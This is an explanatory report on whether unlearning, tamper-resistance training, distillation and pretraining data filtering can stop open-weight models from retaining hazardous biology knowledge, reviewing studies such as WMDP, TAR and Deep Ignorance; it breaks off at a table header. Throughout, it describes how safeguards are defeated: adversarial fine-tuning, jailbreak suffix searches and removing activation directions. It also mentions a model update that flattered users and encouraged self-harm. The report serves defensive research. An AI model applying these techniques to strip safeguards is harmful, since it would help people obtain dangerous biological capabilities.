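# Can unlearning, data filtering or tamper-resistance protect open-weight models from biological misuse?

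## What must a safeguard in an open-weight model withstand, and how is that tested?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights (its trained parameters) anyone can download, run and modify. ChatGPT and Claude are closed: their developers keep the weights on their own servers, and users reach the models over the internet. The difference matters for biological misuse, in which a language model could help someone without much training obtain or make a dangerous pathogen. In May 2025 Claude's developer, Anthropic, switched on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 (O'Brien, Casper et al., *Deep Ignorance*, 2025). Anthropic "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with a basic science background to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

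Many of the protections on a closed model, such as input and output filters, account monitoring and bans for breaking the rules, are outside the model itself. A safeguard must be in the weights to survive a download, and researchers have tried three ways to put one there. Unlearning methods such as RMU change a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. TAR and related methods train a model to resist retraining. Pretraining data filtering removes material about the chosen topics from the data before pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text.

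### What changes when the weights are public

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists the controls a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. The developer can ship a content filter with the model, but anyone running the model can switch the filter off. The developer also cannot see who uses the model or for what, so it cannot check identities or block users. It cannot withdraw the model either. In April 2025, OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written.

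The last change, fine-tuning, is what makes the problem hard. Any user can train the finished model further on a smaller set of data. People already do this to remove safeguards, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned for that purpose.

How much this matters depends on how capable open-weight models are, and the leading ones are close to the best closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) identified the first day a publicly available closed model had matched each leading open model's score on a common index. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the strongest American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached those scores earlier with private models, so the real gap could be longer.

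Other measurements show similar lags. *Open-weight models*, a running series by the research group Epoch AI, reports an average lag of four months in general capability since January 2026, and its October figure for cybersecurity is six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found gaps of four and five months for two open models on a set of narrow cybersecurity tasks, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests. These figures cover general ability and cybersecurity, and the lag in biology could differ. Still, a model that matches the best closed models of September 2026 in general ability is well past Claude Opus 4, the model that prompted Anthropic's precaution.

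### A model that refuses and a model that does not know

Developers usually make a model safe by rewarding it for refusing harmful requests until it does so reliably. This training leaves in place whatever the model learned about viruses during pretraining. Refusal is fragile even without access to the weights. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, took a biology question that the chat model Yi-34B refused to answer and ran an automated search for text to append to it. The search broke the refusal in fewer than 50 steps. This was only one question, but it shows that a model can refuse a question and still contain the answer.

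Attackers can exploit the same structure more directly by fine-tuning the model. O'Brien and colleagues explain this with Jain and colleagues' (2023) finding that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. Refusal training is a form of fine-tuning, so it adds a wrapper that a little more fine-tuning can remove. The attacker's data need not contain any biology. A few examples of a model complying with requests may be enough, because the biological knowledge is already in the model.

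If a developer removes the documents containing certain scientific facts from the training data, an attacker has to find those facts and teach them to the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such facts are precise and come from a small share of the training documents, while a propensity, such as willingness to comply, does not depend on precise information. This is a hypothesis, but it would explain why filtering has worked better against technical knowledge than against toxic language.

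A model may answer a question wrongly because it lacks the knowledge or because a safeguard keeps that knowledge from reaching the output, and the two cases look the same from its answers alone. Researchers can check with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the right answer from the model's internal activations, but a probe that finds nothing may just be too simple. Retraining gives stronger evidence. If the knowledge comes back after brief training on text unrelated to pathogens, the model must already have had it, because that text could not have supplied it.

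### The pressures on a safeguard

Adversarial fine-tuning is fine-tuning meant to remove a safeguard or restore a suppressed ability. If the safeguard relies on the model not knowing a subject, the attacker trains the model on that subject. O'Brien and colleagues did this with two passes through 24,453 documents on biology judged safe enough to study.

Companies routinely fine-tune open models on their own documents, and several studies have found that this can unintentionally weaken safeguards. To test for this, O'Brien and colleagues repeated their attack with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in place of the biology text. Accidental weakening is also a security problem, because an attacker who knows that any text will weaken the safeguard does not need to find specialist data.

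A model that does not know a fact can still use it if the user pastes a scientific paper into the prompt or connects a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and one question for each, asking their models the questions with and without the abstract. They doubt that success with the abstract adds much danger, since a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model. But a novice who has the right paper may still need someone to explain it. Casper and colleagues are less sure what to conclude. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, so a model that lacks knowledge of a field may well be a worse assistant, even with a search tool, than one that has it, but they know of no direct test in large models.

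These pressures can be combined. Users also compress models, merge them, cut out parts of them, or train one model on another's output, and any of these can change how a safeguard behaves. Most research has tested fine-tuning alone. Most developers publish no tampering tests when they release a frontier open-weight model. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one case, gpt-oss, in which the developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

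### Tamper resistance as a cost

With enough fine-tuning on enough data, a user can undo the safeguards of any model. Casper and colleagues conclude that a practical defence can at best make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Tamper resistance is therefore a measure of how much data, computing and skill a user needs to undo a safeguard by changing the model.

Researchers measure the effort an attack takes in several units, which do not convert neatly into one another. The most common is the step, one update of the model's weights after it has processed a batch of text. The number of steps means little without the batch size. In the attack by O'Brien and colleagues, each step covered 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so about 10,000 steps covered 305 million tokens. With one passage per step, the same number of steps would have covered a sixteenth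 of the text. The run took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, or 34 GPU-hours.

Counting the training steps or tokens an attack needs is a convenient way to compare defences, but it is a poor measure of what would stop a real attacker, because most of the effort comes before the first step. O'Brien and colleagues concede that somebody able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the computers, code and expertise to run thousands. Casper and colleagues note that even when a model resists thousands of steps, the attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Moving from a defence that fails after 100 steps to one that fails after 10,000 is therefore a large scientific advance, but it may add little practical protection.

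That leaves data and skill as possible serious barriers. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training text could be the bottleneck, and point out that the WMDP project, the source of their attack documents, cost more than $200,000. That figure supports their argument less than it seems to, because Li and colleagues give it as the cost of developing expert-written exam questions in three fields, whereas the attack documents are published papers from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. Choosing the right papers did take expertise. But nobody, including O'Brien and colleagues, has established how much it would cost to assemble text on the truly dangerous material, or how good that text would have to be.

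### The WMDP benchmark

To tell whether a safeguard has failed, researchers need a measure of what the model knows, and for biology nearly all of these studies use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). A consortium that included the Center for AI Safety, the company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio published it in March 2024. The consortium objected that AI companies kept existing tests private and that each test covered only a few specific routes to harm. A public test would let outsiders measure hazardous knowledge and compare methods for removing it.

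The WMDP benchmark has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,987 on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has six categories, including dual-use virology, the history of biological weapons, and the viral vectors used in gene therapy. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

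Publishing an exam on how to make a biological weapon would be dangerous, so Li and colleagues tested proxy knowledge, which is related to such weapons but was judged safe to publish. They sorted knowledge into three levels. Green is general biology, which a model should keep. Red is information that would directly help someone build a weapon. The questions test the level in between, yellow, which is expert knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to or a component of red knowledge. They assumed that a model that loses yellow knowledge would also lose red knowledge.

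Li and colleagues checked this proxy with 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to release. A small model, Zephyr-7B, had similar accuracy on these and on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is reasonable support for the proxy, but it comes from one model and one method. It also doesn't cover retraining, where the proxy could mislead because text on yellow (proxy) subjects is easy to find. An attack that restores yellow knowledge with little effort may therefore understate the effort needed to restore red (hazardous) knowledge.

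According to Li and colleagues, a low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge it would need to be of help, but a high score does not necessarily mean the model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine facts into a working sequence of steps. GPT-4 already scored 82% on the biology part in 2024, which leaves little room to distinguish between strong models. The test also covers only facts, while real laboratory help may require reading images or using software tools. For an open-weight model, a low score describes only the model as released. Li and colleagues wrote with closed models in mind and state that their work does not address relearning in open ones.

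The multiple-choice format also lets a model score far above chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology. Random guessing among the four options gives 25%, which researchers usually treat as the mark of ignorance. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46%, presumably because the question writers took more care over the correct option and so made it longer. The 50% that O'Brien and colleagues set as the target for their own unfiltered model is only four points above that.

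They made two corrected versions of the test. For the first, they gave three other language models the answer options without the questions, and removed every item that these models could guess. That left 868 questions, so about a third of the original test had been answerable from the options alone. In the second version, which has 1,076 questions, the model sees only the question. The researchers measure how probable it finds each candidate answer separately, correct for length, and count the most probable one as its choice. Since the model cannot compare the options, it cannot pick the one that merely looks right. The researchers removed questions that need the options in view, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers.

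The corrections matter most in tampering tests, where a higher score is meant to show that dangerous knowledge has returned. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false biology, hoping to displace correct knowledge, but the scores often rose. False documents should not teach correct facts, so the likelier explanation, which they favour, is that training on biology-themed text helped the models exploit cues in the test. They saw a similar pattern when they attacked filtered models by altering internal activations instead of weights. The attack was surprisingly effective on the 868 multiple-choice questions but failed on the version that hides the answer options. A score that rises only when the options are shown is weak evidence that the model has regained any knowledge of biology.

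## Can dangerous knowledge be removed after a model is trained?

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so a developer who finds that a finished model contains too much knowledge of virology would rather edit it. Unlearning methods do this with two collections of text, a forget set that covers the knowledge to remove and a retain set that represents what the model should keep. In 2024 the leading method for hazardous biology was RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues published alongside the WMDP benchmark.

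### How RMU works

A language model is a series of layers, each of which turns every token into a list of numbers, the token's activations, and passes them to the next layer. Ordinary training adjusts the model based on its output. RMU instead works on the activations at a single earlier layer (layer 7 in the small model Zephyr-7B), on the theory that later layers can do little with garbled input.

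The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model for reference and draws a random vector $\mathbf{u}$ of length one, which stays the same throughout. For passages $x_f$ from the forget set, each $L_f$ tokens long, the forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\cdot\mathbf{u} \rVert_2^2\right]$$

$M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the activations at token $t$ in the model being edited, and $c$ sets the size of the target. As training lowers this loss, the activations on every hazardous passage move toward the same large, meaningless vector. Li and colleagues first steered activations toward those of a novice in the subject. They then found that the method worked because of the activations' size, so the final version uses a random direction.

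On its own, the forget loss could ruin the model for all text. The retain loss therefore penalises any drift from the frozen copy on harmless passages $x_r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

Training minimizes the weighted sum $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$. A larger $\alpha$ protects general ability more; for Zephyr-7B, $\alpha$ was 1,200. The procedure changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two below it and takes at most a few hundred updates, so it uses far less compute than pretraining.

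Li and colleagues built the biology forget set from the PubMed papers on which they had based their exam questions. They had also built a retain set of general biology, but they used WikiText instead because RMU worked better when the retain set had little in common with the forget set. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after RMU. MMLU is a general-knowledge exam in 57 subjects. Guessing scores 25% on all three measures.

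| Model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU, virology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 |

The first two columns of scores look very good, but the last shows that two of the three models lost essentially all their knowledge of introductory virology, which Li and colleagues wanted to keep. College biology, which is further from the forget set, fell by at most five points. Li and colleagues attribute the virology loss to the retain set, WikiText, which gives the method little information about where hazardous virology ends and textbook virology begins.

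The unlearned models also resisted attacks that did not change the weights. Probes trained on the activations did only slightly better than chance. The automated search that had overcome Yi-34B's refusal in under 50 steps produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. Even so, Li and colleagues suspected that RMU, which changes only three layers, might obscure knowledge more than remove it. When they applied RMU to another model, Mistral-7B, and then fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget set, its cybersecurity score recovered. They did not report the same experiment for biology, but they concluded that RMU "does not mitigate risks from open-source models".

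### Evidence that the knowledge remains

Fine-tuning on the forget set is an ambiguous test of unlearning, because the model may be learning the material again. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by fine-tuning on the retain set, which by construction excludes the hazardous papers. They used the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. Training on ten samples raised its WMDP-Bio score from 29.9% to 61.6%, compared with 64.4% for the original model, and training on a thousand restored the rest of the lost score. Most of the knowledge must therefore have remained in the model after unlearning.

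They also recovered the score without changing any weights. They ran the same hazardous questions through the original and unlearned models and calculated the average difference in activations at each layer. They then removed the direction of that difference from the unlearned model's activations as it answered, and it scored 64.7%. RMU seems to have left the knowledge intact and added a fairly uniform disturbance, which an attacker can remove if they can find it.

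Łucki and colleagues also trained a copy of Zephyr-7B to refuse questions on the same topics. After fine-tuning on ten samples, this copy scored 57.0%, slightly lower than the unlearned model. A third method, negative preference optimisation, which trains the model away from hazardous answers, resisted the attack better, with a score of 52.7%. However, it had lowered the model's general knowledge score by six points before any attack.

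An attack can restore a model's exam score without fully restoring its usefulness as an assistant. In another of their attacks, Łucki and colleagues searched for text to put in front of a question, and the best prefixes raised the RMU model's score to 53.9%. Some of these prefixes did not restore the ability to hold a conversation, and where the model did talk normally, its answers were often confident and wrong. This caveat applies to the prefix attack, whereas fine-tuning lowered the MMLU score by less than two points. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, also found that training on unrelated data almost completely reversed RMU and an older method, LLMU.

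Another way to test whether unlearning erased knowledge or only hid it is to retrain the model on some of the facts it was supposed to forget, then ask about the others. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980. An attacker then retrains the model on the first fact and asks about the second. The first fact doesn't help the model work out the second, so if it now reliably gives the right years for such questions, the years must still have been in the weights, and retraining on some of the hidden facts has made the others accessible again.

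Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ran this test on Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods, including RMU. They used dates of historical events, general exam questions, and 785 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, chosen to overlap as little as possible. For each set, they retrained the unlearned model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. With all three methods, the retrained model reached at least 88% of the accuracy of the original model given the same retraining, provided unlearning had reduced general performance by no more than 5%. Harsher unlearning did not help much. When they strengthened RMU on the historical dates until the model's general performance fell to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the dates.

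The argument depends on the training facts giving no hints about the test facts. Deeb and Roger checked this by inventing people with random birth years, then retraining a model that had never seen the list on part of it. The model's best score on the rest was 31.2%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing. Retraining on several hundred WMDP questions might also teach a model to pick the longest option, but that cannot explain the scores on historical dates, where every option is a year.

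In the one exception, Deeb and Roger first taught the model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning. Two of the three methods kept the ratio below 35%, though RMU again failed. They suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are stored more superficially and are easier to remove. If so, studies that teach a model invented facts and then erase them will overstate how well their methods work on hazardous biology, which models learn in pretraining. A method might also pass the test without removing anything if it hid each fact in a different part of the network.

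### Training against simulated attacks

If brief fine-tuning undoes unlearning, a developer can try to train the model to withstand it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which simulates attacks during training.

TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary, fragile safeguard and then runs two nested loops. In the inner loop the developer plays the attacker, taking the current weights $\theta$ and fine-tuning a copy of them for 64 steps. In the outer loop the developer plays the defender, measuring how well the attacked copy handles hazardous text and adjusting the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The developer then discards the copy and begins again, 750 times in the biology experiments, drawing on several kinds of attack. The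 objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\cdot\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is the tamper-resistance loss after an attack, averaged over the simulated attackers. The second protects general ability, partly by keeping activations on harmless text close to their original values, as RMU does. The two $\lambda$s weight the terms, and for biology the ratio was 4 to 1 in favour of tamper-resistance.

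An exact calculation would have to trace the effect of every weight through all 64 steps of the attack, which may not be feasible. TAR approximates this by treating the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights. It works out the correction at the attacked weights and applies it to the original weights.

The choice of tamper-resistance loss made a large difference. Models trained to maximise the attacker's own training loss raised it sharply for only the first few steps of an attack, after which the attack went ahead as usual. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by maximising entropy, which means pushing the attacked model to spread its predictions evenly over the possible next tokens. By the end of training, this hindered the simulated attacker throughout the attack.

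TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B against 26 fine-tuning attacks meant to restore biosecurity knowledge. The attacks differed in training data, learning rate, batch size, optimiser and number of steps (500 by default). The undefended model scored 70.5% on WMDP-Bio. RMU lowered the score to 31.2%, but the attacks raised it back to 64.9% on average. With TAR, the attacks raised the score only from 28.1% to 35.2%, a much smaller rise than with any earlier method.

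But an average over 26 attackers overstates the protection, because a real attacker needs only one attack that works. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR's resistance varied against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a very common technique that takes little compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. Resistance also varied when the attacker's learning rate fell outside the range covered by the simulated attacks used in training. The defence therefore depended on which attacks the developer had simulated. TAR also made the model less capable in general, lowering accuracy on the rest of MMLU from 67.3% to 54.7%.

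The TAR paper gives grounds for optimism because many people had considered the problem intractable, yet TAR withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning by most of the 26 attackers. Some of those attackers were added because they broke earlier versions of TAR, and the paper showed that a developer could patch particular weaknesses by training against them. But patching may never end, because an attacker can see the finished model and choose a method that the developer did not train against.

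Circuit breaking, another method from 2024, trains a model so that its activations on harmful text point at right angles to their original direction. Łucki and colleagues thought this more promising than RMU's random noise, but it does not train the model to withstand fine-tuning. After Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a circuit-broken Llama-3-8B in five ways, jailbreak prompts succeeded 84.8% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the version with ordinary refusal training.

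### What happened when others tested the defences

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues re-tested TAR and RepNoise, a related defence that trains a model's activations on harmful text to look like noise. They reported that small changes to the attack, such as a different random seed, could defeat a defence that had looked durable. After trying many learning rates and training lengths, Deeb and Roger likewise recovered as much accuracy from a model defended with RepNoise as they got by fine-tuning the undefended model.

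A single run can be badly misleading. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with a newer defence, BECON, on a score where lower means less harmful output after an attack. With three random seeds, RepNoise scored 16, 44 and 37, while BECON scored 27, 25 and 25, so RepNoise did better on the first seed but worse on the other two.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a broader re-test in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used several unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge, then tried eleven ways to recover it, five that changed only the input and six that tampered with the model. They could undo every unlearning method, and fine-tuning was especially effective.

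These results are from 2024 and 2025, on models that are now old. The best recent evidence on refusal is *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including versions with TAR and circuit breaking. For each model and attack, it tried 40 configurations and kept the most damaging one that lowered the model's score on a harder version of MMLU by no more than a tenth. This condition matters because some attacks produce a model that complies with every request but can no longer do much. *TAMPERBENCH* then scored answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (full, specific compliance).

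Every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack. An undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.88. TAR lowered this by 0.12, the clearest gain among the defended versions. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on the general-knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were just as easy to tamper with.

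Hossain and colleagues then retrained models with seven defences themselves, and none of the defences withstood the full set of attacks. Some helped against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps on data that was 2% harmful. With well-chosen settings, a defence called Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 against this attack. This could be useful against accidental damage, but someone who wants to remove the safeguard has no reason to stop at 64 steps or use mostly harmless data.

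TamperBench measures whether a model refuses, so its results are better evidence about TAR and circuit breaking than about whether a model can regain unlearned biology. But the gap between what developers report and what others confirm appears to be general. A review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that papers on tamper resistance often report that their defenses survive thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred.

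### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

All of these methods edit a network that has already learned the dangerous material, and traces of it stay in the weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee et al., 2025) proposes training a new network instead. A developer first unlearns in the usual way, which gives a model that behaves as if it lacked the knowledge. The developer then trains a second network, starting from random weights, to imitate the first one's outputs, a standard technique called distillation. Because the second network learns only from those outputs, it should gain the abilities the first model still shows without the knowledge that remains hidden in its weights. Lee and colleagues found that the knowledge was much harder to restore in the second network than in the first.

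Distillation brings back much of the expense that unlearning was supposed to avoid, because the developer has to train a second network. Lee and colleagues offer a compromise in which the student starts from a partly randomised copy of the unlearned model. Adding more noise makes the result more robust but lengthens the training. Most of their tests used small models and artificial tasks, such as removing one kind of arithmetic while keeping another, although they also tried the method on WMDP. A developer willing to pay for most of a second training run could instead remove the biology from the data and pretrain on what is left, but distillation avoids having to sort through the whole pretraining collection first.

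## Does keeping the material out of the training data work better?

If a developer removes the relevant documents before training, the weights should contain no hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch that differed only in their training data.

### Sorting 410 million documents

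Their pretraining text was about 410 million web documents, or 500 billion tokens. A shorter final phase added 50 billion tokens with more scientific and question-and-answer text. Running a language model over all of this would take a lot of compute, so they began with a keyword search.

The keyword list came from 15,231 papers that the WMDP project had labelled as proxy knowledge. An AI model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted specialised terms from these papers. A term was kept only if proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in the labelled biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. The filter flagged any document containing two or more of them, which amounted to 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the final phase.

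The list missed very little but flagged a lot of harmless text. In a test set that included web pages, it found 98% of the proxy documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were proxy documents, unsurprisingly for a list that included terms like "bioinformatics". O'Brien and colleagues trained a small text classifier, ModernBERT-Large, to check the flagged documents. Nearly all their labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same facts can appear online in many other forms, so they had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles and trained the classifier on those too. They also set its threshold very low, so that even a low score was enough to remove a document. In the final phase, the classifier reduced the share of data removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

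Building both filtering stages and running them over all the data took just 0.83% as much computing as training one model. However, filtering only helps a developer who hasn't yet trained the model.

### What the filtered models knew

The table shows scores in percent for the unfiltered model and three filtered ones. The two biology columns show scores on the corrected versions of WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25%. The last column shows the average score on MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

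| Filter | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Keywords only, both phases | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Keywords only, then keywords and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Keywords and classifier, both phases | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

The filtered models scored close to chance when the answer options were hidden and about ten points above chance when they were shown. Those ten points could come from leftover knowledge or from leftover cues in the answers. General ability hardly changed, even though the keyword-only filter removed about a twelfth of the pretraining documents. O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered models were just worse at multiple-choice tests, by training one filtered model and the unfiltered model on nearly 100,000 practice documents in that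 format. Both gained about two points on biology, so the gap between them remained.

The weakness of the comparison is that the unfiltered model had not learned much either. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio, where Llama 3.1 8B, an open model of similar size, scores 72%. When the answer options were hidden, the filter could have lowered the score by only about 11 points.

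### Ten thousand steps of retraining

O'Brien and colleagues then ran the attack described earlier, which trains a model on the WMDP project's proxy papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Every model's score rose. A model protected by circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of training, but they found the filtered models still "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered one. They plotted the recovery as curves and did not list final scores, so the firm result is only that the filtered models regained some, but not all, of the missing knowledge.

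They describe this as more than ten times the resistance of earlier safeguards. But the keyword list, the attack text and the exam all came from the same collection of papers, so the filter matched the test unusually well. A developer with a vaguer idea of what is dangerous might do worse.

Fine-tuning on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles not chosen for their biology, gave clearer evidence. It quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' biology scores, which suggests that the knowledge was absent from those models and not just suppressed.

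O'Brien and colleagues made the false biology documents mentioned earlier by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the proxy papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert would miss, and the other replaced most of the content with high-school cell biology. Mixing these documents into the final training phase slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice test but gave no clear benefit over filtering alone. They suspect that one reason, besides the exam cues, is that rewriting each paper separately produced errors that did not form a coherent false belief.

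### Better filters

Anthropic ran a similar experiment the same month, covering chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reported that filtering lowered a model's score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose. They call this a 33% reduction because the margin above guessing shrank by a third, but the score fell by only 2.9 points, and the unfiltered model was only slightly better than guessing. They left fine-tuning attacks to future work.

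Their more useful finding is that the classifier that does best in testing can still make a poor filter. They had no labelled documents, so they tested six kinds of classifier on examples written by AI. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written definition of harmful content. But when they used it to double-check the documents caught by a smaller classifier, the resulting model did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained without any filter. They think this happened because the AI-written examples differed too much from real web pages. A developer who picks a filter by its test accuracy, without training models on the filtered data, could easily pick a bad one.

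Both studies filtered whole documents, so a long, mostly harmless article with one bad paragraph was either discarded entirely or kept with that paragraph in it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. A classifier marked each medical token in the training text. In one version, which they call loss masking, the marked tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, called removal, they replaced the marked tokens with a blank placeholder.

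Rathi and Radford found that removing tokens harmed a model's knowledge of biology less than removing documents did, for the same reduction in its medical knowledge. The difference grew with model size. They measured these effects by loss, the average error a model makes in predicting the next token. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. For document removal, the figure was about one-thirtieth. All the filtered models scored near chance on two medical entrance and licensing exams.

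The token-removal model could still be taught to refuse medical questions, although some researchers had worried that a model needs to know a subject in order to refuse questions about it. After the same refusal training, it refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

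Token filtering still depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. They could partly compensate by filtering more aggressively and training a larger model, but this somewhat weakened the model's other capabilities.

### Learning the material in a removable part

Another response to bad labels is to train the model on everything but control where it stores what it learns. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Text labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights. When the model trained on text labelled as safe, the researchers switched those weights off so that it learned to work without them. Unlabelled text could change all the weights. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

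This method handles biology that the labels miss better than filtering does. A filter leaves such text in the training data, and the model learns from it as usual. With reserved weights, unlabelled biology mostly updates those weights once they have begun to specialise, so the developer deletes what the model learned from it along with the rest. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After deletion, the model retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from fewer than one million Spanish tokens.

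The main experiment used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. The model had less biology knowledge than filtered models of equal general ability, but needed about 5% more training compute to match the general performance of an unfiltered model. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore its biology knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model, compared with 85 to 92 million for filtered models and 13 million for a model treated with RMU.

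In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects, with a separate removable module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer could keep the full model for vetted users and delete the virology module before publishing the weights. In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting modules gave nearly the same results as filtering. When half the training data had no labels, deleting modules worked much better than filtering. The model with modules deleted performed as well on the removed subjects as the ordinary model had 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model performed as well as the ordinary model had at 85%.

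These results are encouraging, particularly because the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects widened as the models grew. But Roland and colleagues tested recovery with only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, a tiny fraction of the number used in the *Deep Ignorance* attack, and they don't know whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation.

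### Training against the subject during pretraining

Developers normally discard the documents that a filter rejects. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used them as negative examples. They removed the most medical fifth of their training text and pretrained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the rejected documents, adjusting the weights so that the model predicted that text worse. Earlier researchers had found that gradient ascent damages a finished model's general abilities, but here the ordinary training between ascent steps limited the harm.

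They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed and counted the tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the counts in millions. In this experiment, they used RMU only in addition to filtering.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering plus RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
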